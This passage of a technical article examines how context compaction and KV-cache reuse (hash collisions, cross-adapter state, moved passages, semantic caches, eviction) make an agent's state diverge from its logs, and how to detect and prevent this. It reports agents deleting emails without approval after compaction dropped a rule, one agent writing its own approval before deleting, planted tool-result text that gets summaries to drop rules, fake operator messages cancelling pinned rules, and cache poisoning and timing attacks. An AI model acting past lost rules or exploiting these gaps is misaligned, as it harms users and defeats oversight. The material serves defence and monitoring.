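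Wang and colleagues later tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and an instruction much like Yue's. When the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, they compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt, which has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. They produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with short messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

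The summary had kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped the rule (37 percent). These rates are rough because there were only 20 separate summaries. They make Yue's explanation more credible, but can't show what happened on her computer.

### How often agents break a rule after losing it

Chen measured the effect in a more controlled experiment. In each scenario, an agent gets a rule, does a long stretch of routine work, and then receives a request that would break the rule. Five of the nine rules are ordinary company policies, such as not emailing anyone outside the company or not spending more than $100. The other four are safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checks the agent's final tool call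 for the forbidden action, so the violation rate doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

Chen ran 1,323 episodes, 27 for each of seven models in each of seven conditions. With the rule in the full context, no model broke it. After a single compaction, the violation rate was 30 percent, ranging from 0 for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies but only 6 for safety norms. This matters because operators have to put company policies in the context, as no model could know them from training.

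For five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether the compacted context still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0 percent in the 90 episodes where it did and 38 percent in the 315 where it didn't. Two thirds of these episodes included text meant to crowd out the rule or get it removed, so the share that lost the rule isn't typical. A test on GLM-5.1 gives better evidence that losing the rule caused the violations. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60 percent of episodes, and the same summary with the rule restored led to none.

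Chen rules out length as the cause because GLM-5.1 also committed no violations in a long context that had not been compacted, but that context had only 5,900 tokens. Wang and colleagues placed rules at the start of 100,000 tokens of agent activity and then had a model choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. Without compaction, the model chose correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when there was no rule. When the rule came after the compacted context, right before the question, the figure was about 98 percent. So a model may fail to follow a rule that is still present in a very long context.

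Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, to separate the effect of the summary from that of the agent. The table gives the violation rates for the company policies, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

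GLM looked safe when working from its own summaries but broke the rules in about half the episodes when working from DeepSeek's or Claude's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. That is a bit too strong, since DeepSeek broke the rules nearly three times as often as Claude when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Still, GLM's summaries kept the rate low for every agent. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries should therefore test again for lost rules, even if the agent stays the same.

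How a rule reaches the model matters at least as much. Chen gave the same company policies to three models through different channels and then compacted the conversation. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry, and 33 when it came from a tool. After the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue that it had written her rule into its memory. That would help only if the harness reloads the memory after each compaction.

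Chen's headline figure comes from summaries with a tight word limit. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 percent after four rounds. The problem also occurred outside Chen's own harness. With the summariser from LangMem, an open-source memory library, violations reached 95 percent for DeepSeek and 70 percent for GLM, in 20 runs each.

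An attacker can also make a summary drop a rule. The attacker in Chen's tests could only place text where the agent would read it, such as in a tool result, and used that text to influence the summary. One fixed text had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Chen kept the most effective of several versions for each model, violations of the company policies reached 65 percent for Claude and 100 percent for DeepSeek. Someone who reads the full transcript would still see the rule. Comparing the old rules with the new context reveals the loss whatever caused it, and investigators can find the planted text in the stored original.

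### Why task scores hardly move

Salle and colleagues ran agents on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour, and set compaction to start at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though lower thresholds meant many more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored only 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

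The summaries lost rules over the course of a run. The program-rebuilding task comes with three rules against cheating, one of which forbids internet access. On average, the first summary in a run left out about one of the three and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule missing from one summary stays missing from later ones.

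Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction began. The summaries left out 6.2 percent of the instructions about features to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. A second model, acting as judge, found somewhat more losses overall but the same broad pattern.

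These findings are compatible with Chen's. A benchmark score measures the finished product, and an agent can usually recover what it needs to build that product from its own files. A rule about conduct isn't in those files, and breaking it may not affect the score. Breaking a rule against copying someone else's code may even raise the score.

A lost rule also does no harm unless it becomes relevant again. The chance that a summary drops a rule and the agent then breaks it is

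$$P(\text{dropped}) \times P(\text{comes up} \mid \text{dropped}) \times P(\text{broken} \mid \text{dropped and comes up}).$$

In Chen's scenarios the second factor is 1, because the forbidden request always follows. In the coding sessions, half of the dropped instructions never came up again. The agents broke 7 of the 24 that did come up, or 2.6 percent of all 269 instructions. Chen's 30 percent is therefore a good estimate of the failure rate when the rule is tested right after compaction, but not of the failure rate in ordinary sessions.

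The share of instructions that survived also differs greatly between the studies. It was 81 percent in the coding sessions but averaged 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' study. Their results ranged from 0 to 98 percent, and the average includes two methods that kept almost nothing because no language model wrote a summary. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept 98 percent of rules in research sessions and 6.7 percent in chats. The chats were especially hard because each combined many separate conversations, so the rule had little to do with most of the text. In the coding sessions, by contrast, more than a third of the instructions described features, which a summariser needs to continue the work. A developer can't take a survival rate from any of these studies and has to measure it on their own system.

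Log-keepers can also blame compaction too readily. Of the instructions that came up again in the coding sessions, agents broke 19 percent of those the summary had kept and 29 percent of those it had dropped. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated at rebuilding programs, it started before the first compaction. If a violation follows a compaction, the log-keeper should read the summary before deciding on the cause.

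### Summaries that customers can't read

All three studies used readable summaries, even for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's compaction service instead returns an encrypted item that the company calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI likewise tells developers to store an encrypted item and send it back unchanged, according to a copy of its documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Customers can store these items but can't check whether they contain a particular rule, and none of the three studies measured how often rules are lost from them.

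Some of the new context may still be readable. OpenAI says the new context can include items from the old one, and its sample response shows the user's original message in plain text beside the encrypted item. The customer can confirm that a rule survived if it appears in a readable message like this. Otherwise, the customer has to treat it as unknown whether the rule survived, since the encrypted part may contain it.

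An encrypted item can also make the readable log incomplete. If a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction saves the tool's definition inside the item. OpenAI also suggests keeping requests small by dropping the messages that came before the item. The model can then call a tool that no later request defines in readable form. Software can safely stop sending the older messages, but the log-keeper should never delete them.

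Anthropic's documentation is less clear about whether developers can read the summary. An earlier page described a compaction block "containing the summary". The current overview lets developers write their own summary prompt but doesn't specify whether they can read the resulting block. Developers should open a block to check. They can guarantee a readable summary by writing it in their own software, but on models that tie encrypted reasoning to the messages before it, any recent turns the software keeps will lose their reasoning.

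A log should mark where compaction happened, even if it can't include the summary. benbrandt's *Session Compaction* proposes a standard way for agents to report compaction to the program that displays the conversation. The proposal makes the summary optional because some agents provide one in plain text, while others give only start and end signals or an encrypted result.

### Keeping rules in force

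The most direct remedy is what Chen calls constraint pinning. The harness keeps the rules outside the conversation and inserts them word for word after each compaction. In the main experiment, this reduced violations to 0 for all seven models, even with planted text. It added about 47 tokens per compaction, less than 0.5 percent of a 10,000-token history. In a separate test, the agents completed 99 percent of permitted actions, so the reminder didn't make them refuse legitimate work.

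Pinning also makes the log easier to check. Deciding whether a paraphrase preserves a rule takes judgement, but a text search can confirm that a pinned rule is in the next input.

Restating or pinning a rule doesn't always work. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In one session, it wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted the emails. Misleading summaries may be part of the reason. At least one described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and restating the rule left that description in place. In Chen's tests, a fake operator message cancelling the pinned rules led to violations in 17 percent of episodes. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced this only to 10 percent. A model can't reliably tell a real operator's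 message from a fake one if both are only text in its context.

To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the rules, depending on the type of session. Extraction took at most 13 seconds of processing for 100,000 tokens of conversation. Because the small model extracts rules only from user messages, it would miss a company policy in a document that the agent opened. It also has no step for removing a rule that the user withdraws, so a developer would have to add one.

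Telling the summariser to preserve every constraint helps less. In the chats, it raised the share of surviving rules from 1.3 to 24.8 percent with one model and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent with another. An operator who controls the system prompt can protect permanent rules much better by putting them there, provided that the harness preserves the system prompt. Keeping the opening turns word for word also prevented all violations in Chen's tests, where the rule always came first, but it wouldn't protect an instruction that the user gives halfway through.

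For actions that would do serious harm, it is better to enforce the rule in code. The deletion tool in the inbox experiment had no approval step of its own, so the only safeguard was the model's memory of the instruction. A tool that required the user's confirmation before deleting anything would have prevented all 30 failures. Chen's violation checker shows how practical this can be. It checks the tool call for a forbidden recipient, database command or purchase, and a harness could run the same test before carrying out the call. Code can't easily enforce an instruction such as "use the primary source when you cite something", so such rules still depend on the model's context.

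### What to store, and what to show the monitor

Storing both versions of the context takes almost no extra space, because the log already contains the old one and a summary of 860 tokens takes less than 4 kB. Along with the summary, the log should record which messages the harness kept, which model wrote the summary, and what prompt it was given. If the summary is encrypted, the log should contain the encrypted item itself.

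A model can do the line-by-line comparison, but it needs testing first. The judge that Wang and colleagues used agreed with a person on all 50 summaries checked. Salle and colleagues also found good agreement on 110 summaries, but in 16 of the 21 disagreements the judge marked a rule as kept when the person marked it as dropped, which is the worse kind of error for a log-keeper. One of the judges in a cross-check by Chen was useless because it labelled every rule as dropped. Testing a judge on a few dozen hand-labelled summaries would reveal that problem.

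The monitor needs the rules as well as the compacted context. If it sees only the compacted context, it can tell what the agent had to work with but may miss a violation because the rule is no longer there. The full history would let it spot the violation, but without the compacted context it may misjudge the reason. Monitors miss more in very long transcripts, so a good alternative to giving it both in full is to show it the context that the model received and a list of every rule the user or operator has set, each marked as present in that context or missing from it. The list should reach the monitor as soon as the harness has compacted the conversation, so that a missing rule can be put back before the agent acts.

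## Matching reused cache entries to the request

Prefix caching causes a state mismatch if the server reuses an entry that doesn't belong to the request. Unlike compaction, it doesn't change the tokens that the model receives. The server stores each entry under a label called a key, which it later uses to find the entry.

### How a server finds a stored prefix

Prefix caching works on blocks, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the server splits a prompt into blocks of equal size and gives block $i$ the hash

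$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ b_i,\ e_i),$$

where $b_i$ stands for the block's own tokens, $h_{i-1}$ for the hash of the block before it (its parent), and $e_i$ for anything else that has to be part of the key, such as a digest of an image. Since every hash includes the parent's, $h_3$ depends on all the tokens in the first three blocks. The server looks up $h_1$, $h_2$ and so on, reuses entries until a lookup fails, and runs prefill on the rest.

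Suppose that a block holds four tokens and that each word is one token. Three requests arrive one after another:

| Request | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Answer questions about rivers | in one short sentence | and name your source | Nothing, as the cache is empty |
| Second | Answer questions about rivers | in one short sentence | and use metric units | Blocks 1 and 2 |
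| Third | Answer questions about lakes | in one short sentence | and name your source | Nothing |

The third request repeats two blocks of the first word for word. But "lakes" changes $h_1$, which changes $h_2$ and $h_3$, so the server finds none of the three in its cache. This is correct, because the keys and values for "sentence" depend partly on whether "rivers" or "lakes" came before.

The reuse in the second request leaves the log valid, because a token's state never depends on later tokens. If two requests $x$ and $y$ agree on their first $n$ tokens, and the same weights and settings process both,

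$$x_{1:n} = y_{1:n} \;\Rightarrow\; S(x)_{1:n} = S(y)_{1:n}$$

up to rounding. The state of the first eight tokens is the same whether the server computed it for the first request or the second. Someone who rebuilds the state from the second request's log gets the right result without knowing that the first request ever existed.

vLLM caches only full blocks. With blocks of four tokens, a prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one reuses eight, and the server recomputes the other two. This wastes a little work but can't make the state wrong.

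A reused cache entry can be relied on to match the request only if identical cache keys always correspond to identical tokens and both requests use the same model weights and settings. Real systems have violated both conditions. Some newer systems also deliberately reuse entries without requiring the prefix to match, so that they can reuse more of the cache.

### Different inputs with the same key

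A hash has a fixed length, so two different blocks can in principle have the same hash, which is called a collision. The model then runs on state computed from other text, while the log shows the text the user sent.

vLLM had a weakness of this kind, which the public catalogue of security flaws lists as CVE-2025-25183. At the time, vLLM computed its hashes with Python's built-in `hash()` function. The first block has no parent, which Python represents as `None`, and since Python 3.12 the hash of `None` has been a predictable constant. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, explains that someone who knew the prompts in use could therefore fill the cache on purpose with state from a colliding prompt.

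The flaw has a low severity score of 2.6 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* describes an attack as complex, requiring some privileges and an action by another user, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The low score seems fair for most operators, but anyone who keeps logs has more reason to care, because a successful attack would leave no trace in the transcript.

Version 0.7.2 still used `hash()`, but it started the chain from a value that changed each time vLLM ran, which made collisions hard to predict. They could still happen by chance, but OSV's estimate is only one in a trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages with an average prompt length of 300. At a billion requests a day, that is about one collision every three years. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists no workaround for older versions.

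The better remedy is SHA-256, a cryptographic hash that makes collisions impractical to find even for someone who knows the starting value. vLLM has used it by default since version 0.11. It adds little time. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a developer measured the time to hash 50,000 tokens, which rose from 0.83 to 3.64 milliseconds on an Apple M2 processor and from 1.53 to 7.78 milliseconds on an Intel server processor. vLLM still offers a faster non-cryptographic hash, with a warning that it raises the risk of collisions, so the log should include the `--prefix-caching-hash-algo` setting. To compare keys between machines, operators should choose `sha256_cbor`, because the default's hashes may differ between versions of Python or vLLM.

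Even a perfect hash can't distinguish two inputs if the software doesn't hash the part that differs. From version 0.7.0 until 0.9.0, vLLM identified an image by its raw pixel data without its width and height. *CVE-2025-46722* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the example of a 30 × 100 image and a 100 × 30 image with the same sequence of pixels, which could get the same hash. MITRE's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025) classifies this as "Incomplete Comparison with Missing Factors". The same mistake is much more common, and more damaging, when the missing factor is the model's configuration.

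### State from another adapter

Large services run copies of a model on many servers, called workers. Each worker has its own prefix cache, and some services add a shared store so that one worker can reuse state computed by another. Software called a connector links each worker's cache to the shared store and builds the store's keys.

Workers may use the same base model with different adapters, which are small sets of learned changes to the weights that suit the model to one task or customer. The same tokens produce different attention keys and values under different adapters, so a worker includes the adapter in its own cache keys. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the shared store also distinguishes entries by adapter. The paper uses "provenance" to mean the conditions behind a cache entry, including the adapter,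 the version and precision of the weights, the number format of the cache, and who may share the entry.

Song and colleagues first read the source code of three connectors for vLLM: LMCache's connector, vLLM's own filesystem store, and an integration with the Mooncake store. All three build their keys from the tokens and a few coarse facts such as the model's name. None receives the adapter's identity, the weights' version or precision, or the sharing permission. Because the connectors have separate implementations, Song and colleagues attribute these omissions to the shared idea of keying on content rather than to a mistake in any one connector. One deployment guide for a shared store already tells operators to start a new namespace whenever weights, precision or adapters change.

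They then ran vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, in more than 160 configurations with 12 models from 7 families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a typical test, one worker stored the state for a prompt, and a second worker with a different configuration requested the state for the same tokens. To get the correct output for comparison, they reran the second worker without the shared store. Two of the three vLLM connectors failed in these tests, and the evidence on Mooncake comes only from its source code.

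The clearest harm came from two adapters that had learned opposite ways of labelling reviews. On 100 short reviews, the second adapter's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64 when it was given the first adapter's state: 32 correct answers became wrong, and 2 wrong answers became correct. On 200 film reviews, accuracy fell from 0.945 to 0.715. This happened without an attack or an error message, and a log of these requests would show the correct prompt and adapter even where the answer was wrong.

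Opposite adapters are close to the worst case, and other differences in provenance had very different effects:

| What differed | What happened |
|---|---|
| English and French adapters | 25 of 30 outputs changed |
| Version of the weights (opposite labelling) | On vLLM, accuracy fell by 14.3 points for the smallest model but by only 1.4 for the largest, which could be chance |
| Precision of the weights | 34 of 40 outputs changed in one test, with no significant loss of accuracy in the graded tasks |
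| Number type of the cached state (SGLang) | Accuracy fell to about 0.47 on reviews and to zero on reasoning problems |

Reusing state from another configuration does little damage if both configurations would have reached the same answer. For example, the instruction-tuned version of a base model had an accuracy of 0.94 with or without the base model's state. The reuse still creates a mismatch with the log, because nobody could reproduce the state from what was logged.

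A further experiment varied only how much of the cached prefix was foreign, keeping the reviews, model and adapters the same. The second worker recomputed the rest. Accuracy was 0.92 with no foreign state and 0.76 when a quarter of the prefix, or 33 tokens, was foreign. It stayed at about that level up to 220 tokens, the whole prompt. The share of answers carrying the other adapter's label rose from 8 to 25 percent. This is good evidence that the cached state caused the errors. Alerts shouldn't ignore short cache hits, since a few dozen foreign tokens caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

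To see how often this might happen in practice, Song and colleagues sent 600 requests, using 32 system prompts, to a fleet of two workers with 16-bit weights and two with 8-bit weights. When a load balancer spread the requests over all the workers, 10 percent of requests received state from the other kind of worker. Sticky routing, which keeps sending related requests to the same worker, almost eliminated the problem. Under load balancing, the rate rose from 3 percent with 8 system prompts to 16 percent with 128, because the workers' own caches overflowed and the workers used the shared store more often.

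These rates come from workers on a single machine, because public traces of real traffic don't record provenance. They also concern differences in weight precision, which rarely harmed accuracy, so the 10 percent can't properly be combined with the 30-point fall for adapters.

Updates are a more worrying case because every service has them. A newly started worker's own cache is empty, so it reads the shared store on every request. When Song and colleagues started a worker with new weights after a worker with the old weights had filled the store, all 100 requests received outdated state. Accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.92 when the new worker couldn't use the old entries.

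### Putting provenance and permission into the key

The remedy proposed by Song and colleagues is a contract between the serving program and the shared store. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be two configurations, and let $S(x,c)$ be the state that configuration $c$ produces for tokens $x$. The contract has two conditions:

1. If $S(x,c_1) \neq S(x,c_2)$, then $\mathrm{key}(x,c_1) \neq \mathrm{key}(x,c_2)$.
2. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ may not share entries, then $\mathrm{key}(x,c_1) \neq \mathrm{key}(x,c_2)$.

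The first condition keeps the model's state consistent with the log. If the key covers every setting that affects the state, a hit can only return state that the current request would have produced. The second condition protects privacy. Cached prompts get faster responses, so an outsider could otherwise use response times to find out what someone else has sent.

Operators can keep customers' cache entries apart by adding a value called a salt to the cache key. vLLM accepts a `cache_salt` with each request and mixes it into the first block's hash, which changes every later hash too, so only requests with the same salt can share entries. The audited connectors dropped the salt on the way to the shared store, so an observer on another worker could use response times to identify which of 100 candidate prompts a customer had sent, with 93 percent accuracy. SGLang 0.5.20 also keeps salted requests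 apart in its shared store, but an earlier release didn't, so the log should record the release.

A cache hit across two salts doesn't by itself make the log wrong, since a salt has no effect on the state. Giving each customer its own salt still helps keep the log accurate, because it prevents one customer's request from supplying state to another's and so limits the harm from any other fault in the key.

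A cache key can identify an adapter by its number, its name or a fingerprint of its contents. Two workers may number the same adapter differently, so a key that contains the number would block legitimate reuse. A key that contains the name can allow reuse that should be blocked. SGLang 0.5.20 identifies an adapter by its name and file path, and when Song and colleagues replaced the file's contents, the new adapter received the old one's state. A fingerprint of the contents avoids both problems. For a 40 MB adapter, it took about a second the first time and 0.06 seconds after that. The code that stores entries and the code that looks them up must build the key from the same information. If only one of them includes the adapter, no request finds its own entries, and caching stops working without any error.

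Operators can test whether a key is complete by keeping the tokens fixed, changing one setting, and comparing both the state and the key before and after. If the state changes and the key doesn't, the key is missing that setting. A salt doesn't change the state, so for salts they check that the key changes whenever sharing is forbidden. On a small Qwen model, a key built from tokens alone failed for all five settings in the test. The improved key failed only for a position-encoding setting that Song and colleagues had deliberately left out, and it passed once they added that setting.

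The test can't find a setting that nobody thinks to vary. Position settings such as YaRN belong on the list.

Including provenance in the cache key eliminated the wrong hits in every case that Song and colleagues tested, and legitimate reuse continued. Response times on cache hits changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, well within the 3-millisecond variation between repeated runs.

The main drawback of the new keys is the extra storage, because each configuration needs its own copy of every prefix it uses. Twelve prefixes took 214 MB with the old keys, however many configurations used them, but with the new keys they took 428 MB for two configurations and 856 MB for four. In one test where the store was too small for the extra copies, the wait for the first token rose from 0.024 to 0.065 seconds, and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. An operator should therefore enlarge the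 store before changing the keys.

### Passages reused in a new position

Chained hashes find a passage only if everything before it is the same. This limits reuse in systems that put the same documents into many prompts, in varying order and after different instructions. *RelaxKV* (2026) describes the alternative, position-independent caching, in which the server processes a passage separately and reuses its state wherever the passage appears.

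When a passage moves, its cached state is wrong in two ways. Its keys encode the old position, which the server can correct exactly by rotating them. The state also reflects the text that came before the passage last time, if any, instead of the text that comes before it now. Suppose that passage $p$ followed text $a$ when the server stored its state and follows text $b$ now, where $a$ is empty if the server processed the passage on its own. After correcting the positions, the server supplies the part of $S(ap)$ that belongs to $p$, but the log implies the corresponding part of $S(bp)$.

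To measure the difference, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DARIC*, scale every key and value vector to length 1 and compute

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left(\lVert \hat K_{\text{reused}} - \hat K_{\text{full}} \rVert + \lVert \hat V_{\text{reused}} - \hat V_{\text{full}} \rVert\right),$$

where "full" refers to an ordinary prefill of the whole prompt. Each distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. With correct prefix caching, $\Delta$ is 0 up to rounding. A small $\Delta$ doesn't quite prove that two states agree, because the scaling hides differences in length.

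In the tests, $\Delta$ was largest at the start of a passage. It also grew from one passage to the next and with the number of passages in the prompt. The growth makes sense because a later passage has more text before it, and a state computed separately takes none of that text into account.

The missing influence makes answers worse even without an attack. In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the state for 30 percent of the context in a question-answering test. Accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.82 to 0.61 for Qwen3-8B. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (2026) reports that the loss remains substantial after the position correction because the reused passages never attended to one another.

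The usual repair is to recompute a small share of the tokens using the full prompt as context. In the same test, recomputing 10 percent of the reused tokens with the best method brought Llama back to 0.68 and Qwen to 0.80. The other 90 percent keep their old state, so the model's internal state still differs from what the log implies.

Sharing moved passages between users also creates a security problem. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who could only send ordinary requests to such a service could change other users' answers, even when those users' prompts contained nothing malicious. The attack had an average success rate of 94 percent.

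An operator whose logs must match the model's internal state should turn off this kind of reuse. If that takes too much compute, the server should at least process each passage on its own before storing it, and never reuse state from the middle of an earlier prompt. The state then depends only on the logged tokens, the boundaries between passages, and the list of recomputed tokens, so no unlogged text influences it and someone with those three things could rebuild it. It still differs from the state an ordinary prefill would produce.

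### Answers to a similar question

Semantic caches match questions by meaning, even if the wording differs. They turn each question into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and treat a stored question as a match if the two vectors are similar enough. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists AWS and Microsoft among the companies that have adopted the technique. Some semantic caches return the stored answer to the earlier question, and others reuse that question's KV state.

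When a system returns a cached answer, the model never runs on the new question. It wrote the answer in response to an older question, perhaps from a different user, and in the context of that earlier conversation. The log shows the new question followed by the answer, so a reader would assume that the model had read that question. This is an extreme input mismatch, whereas reusing the KV state of a similar prompt causes a state mismatch.

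Strong hashes can't help here, because the aims conflict. A good hash changes completely when one word changes, so that different inputs stay apart. A semantic key should hardly change when somebody rewords a question. But "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" are also close in wording and need different answers. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* derives a lower limit on the errors for a single stored answer:

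$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hit}) \geq 1 - \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{hit})}.$$

Here $P(\text{right})$ is the share of incoming questions that the stored answer fits, and $P(\text{hit})$ is the share for which the cache returns it. If the answer fits 3 percent of questions and the cache returns it for 4 percent, at least a quarter of those hits are wrong.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measured the errors on two public collections, one of chat prompts and one of web searches. The table gives the share of all requests that the cache answered and the share it answered wrongly.

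| Similarity threshold | Chat prompts: answered / wrong | Web searches: answered / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% / 11.4% | 85.6% / 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% / 5.2% | 28.1% / 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% / 2.7% | 10.9% / 1.4% |

A check by human readers suggests that the true error rates are somewhat lower, because the collections' labels mark some good answers as wrong. But raising the threshold removes most of the benefit before it removes all of the errors. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why no threshold can solve the problem. If a question that needs a different answer scores at least as high as one that needs the same answer, any threshold that accepts the correct match also accepts the wrong one. Even an identical question doesn't guarantee a correct hit, since the stored answer may have been wrong from the start.

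A second model can check borderline matches before the cache uses them. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, each check took about 33 milliseconds, which added 9 to 19 milliseconds to the average request. An off-the-shelf checker helped a little with the chat prompts, but on the web searches it did worse than adjusting the threshold. After training on examples from the same collection, the checker did better than the threshold alone at every setting in the main comparison.

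Operators also need to keep measuring the error rate, because traffic changes. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) used the first tenth of a stream of requests to set a threshold meant to keep wrong answers below 1 percent. The later requests covered different topics, and the error rate rose to more than 11 times that limit. Their own system sends the model a random sample of the requests that the cache could answer, then compares the model's answers with the cached ones. It stayed within its limit in all 15 tests, but at a limit of 1 percent it could answer only 6.9 percent of web searches from the cache.

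These checks reduce wrong answers, but even a correct cached answer doesn't show what the model would have done with the logged input. Semantic caching is therefore a bad choice for an agent whose actions someone may have to explain later, though it may be fine for a help page.

### Log fields that reveal a wrong hit

A transcript looks the same whether a cache hit was right or wrong, so the server has to record where the reused state came from. vLLM can already provide much of this information by publishing an event whenever it stores blocks. The event includes the blocks' hashes, the parent block's hash, the token IDs, the adapter's name, the storage medium and any extra keys used in the hash. Newer versions also have a field for whether the blocks are local or remote. LMCache's *KV Cache Events* describes similar records for its shared store.

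However, these events describe what enters and leaves the cache. For its Dynamo software, NVIDIA lists event types for storing, removing and clearing blocks, but none for reusing them. The operator therefore has to log with each response how many tokens came from a cache, whether that cache was the worker's own or the shared one, and the hash of the last reused block. That hash also covers the whole prefix before that block, so this one 32-byte hash is enough to find the matching events.

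A program can then compare each reused entry with the request:

| Wrong hit | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Hash collision | The token numbers in the storage event and those at the same positions in the request |
| Image mix-up | Digests of the complete image files, together with their width and height |
| Wrong provenance | The adapter's fingerprint, weight version, weight precision and cache format of the worker that wrote the entry and the worker that read it |
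| Forbidden sharing | The salts of the two requests, or digests of them |
| Moved passage | The parent hash under which the server stored the passage and the one it has in the new prompt |
| Semantic match | The earlier question and its context, the similarity score and the threshold |

Any difference in the first five rows calls for an alert. The comparison has to cover each block, because different workers may have written different blocks of the same prefix. Semantic matches are almost never exact, so each should have a visible label in the transcript and a link to the response it copied.

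The adapter's name in the standard events isn't enough to identify the adapter, because the name stays the same when somebody replaces the adapter's contents. The version and precision of the weights also need their own fields. Both are fixed while a worker is running, so the worker can compute one digest of them when it starts and attach it to every cache entry it writes.

A hit on the shared store that shouldn't be possible is a quicker warning sign. Song and colleagues detected wrong hits with `need_to_load`, an internal vLLM counter of the tokens that a request loads from the shared store instead of recomputing. If the counter is above zero for the first request after a weight update, the new model is probably using state computed by the old one.

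Customers of closed models usually see only how many tokens came from the cache, not what produced them, so they have to ask the provider which settings its cache keys include. The comparisons also can't detect an entry that changes after the server has stored it correctly. If an entry has no provenance fields, the operator can only recompute the response with caching turned off.

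## Checking that cached entries were not dropped or altered

A server can find the right cache entry and still give the model a state that the logged tokens would not produce. The serving software may have deleted or rounded parts of the state to save memory, or a fault or an intruder may have changed it. Deletion and rounding are easier to deal with because operators choose them and the software can report exactly what it did.

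### How a server chooses which entries to delete

A cache eviction policy is a rule that selects which tokens' keys and values stay when the cache has to shrink. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) defines the compression ratio as the share of entries deleted, so a ratio of 0.7 leaves 30 percent. Some other papers report the share that remains, so a ratio in a log should be labeled as the share deleted or the share kept.

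They tested five policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using system prompts that combined two unrelated instructions:

| Policy | Entries it keeps | Instruction it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four tokens and the most recent ones | The later one |
| H2O | Those that later tokens attended to most | The later one |
| SnapKV | Those that the last few tokens attend to most | The later one |
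| TOVA | Those that the very last token attends to most | The confidentiality instruction, in either order |
| K-Norm | Those with the shortest key vectors | The earlier one, slightly |

For StreamingLLM, the last column follows from the rule. H2O and SnapKV probably have the same bias because tokens tend to attend to their neighbours.

Most eviction policies select which tokens to keep separately for each layer and key-value head, as *Random Attention* (2026) notes. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads each, which means 288 separate decisions about every token. A token can be kept in some heads and dropped from others, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model still had a particular sentence. *Random Attention* also distinguishes eviction from sparse attention, in which the server keeps every entry but the model reads only some of them at each step. An entry that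 the model skips at one step is still available at the next.

A token whose cache entry is gone may still influence the answer through later tokens' entries, as with the deleted homework sentence earlier. A list of the surviving entries therefore shows what the model could still attend to, but it may not show everything that shaped the answer.

### Some rules fail long before others

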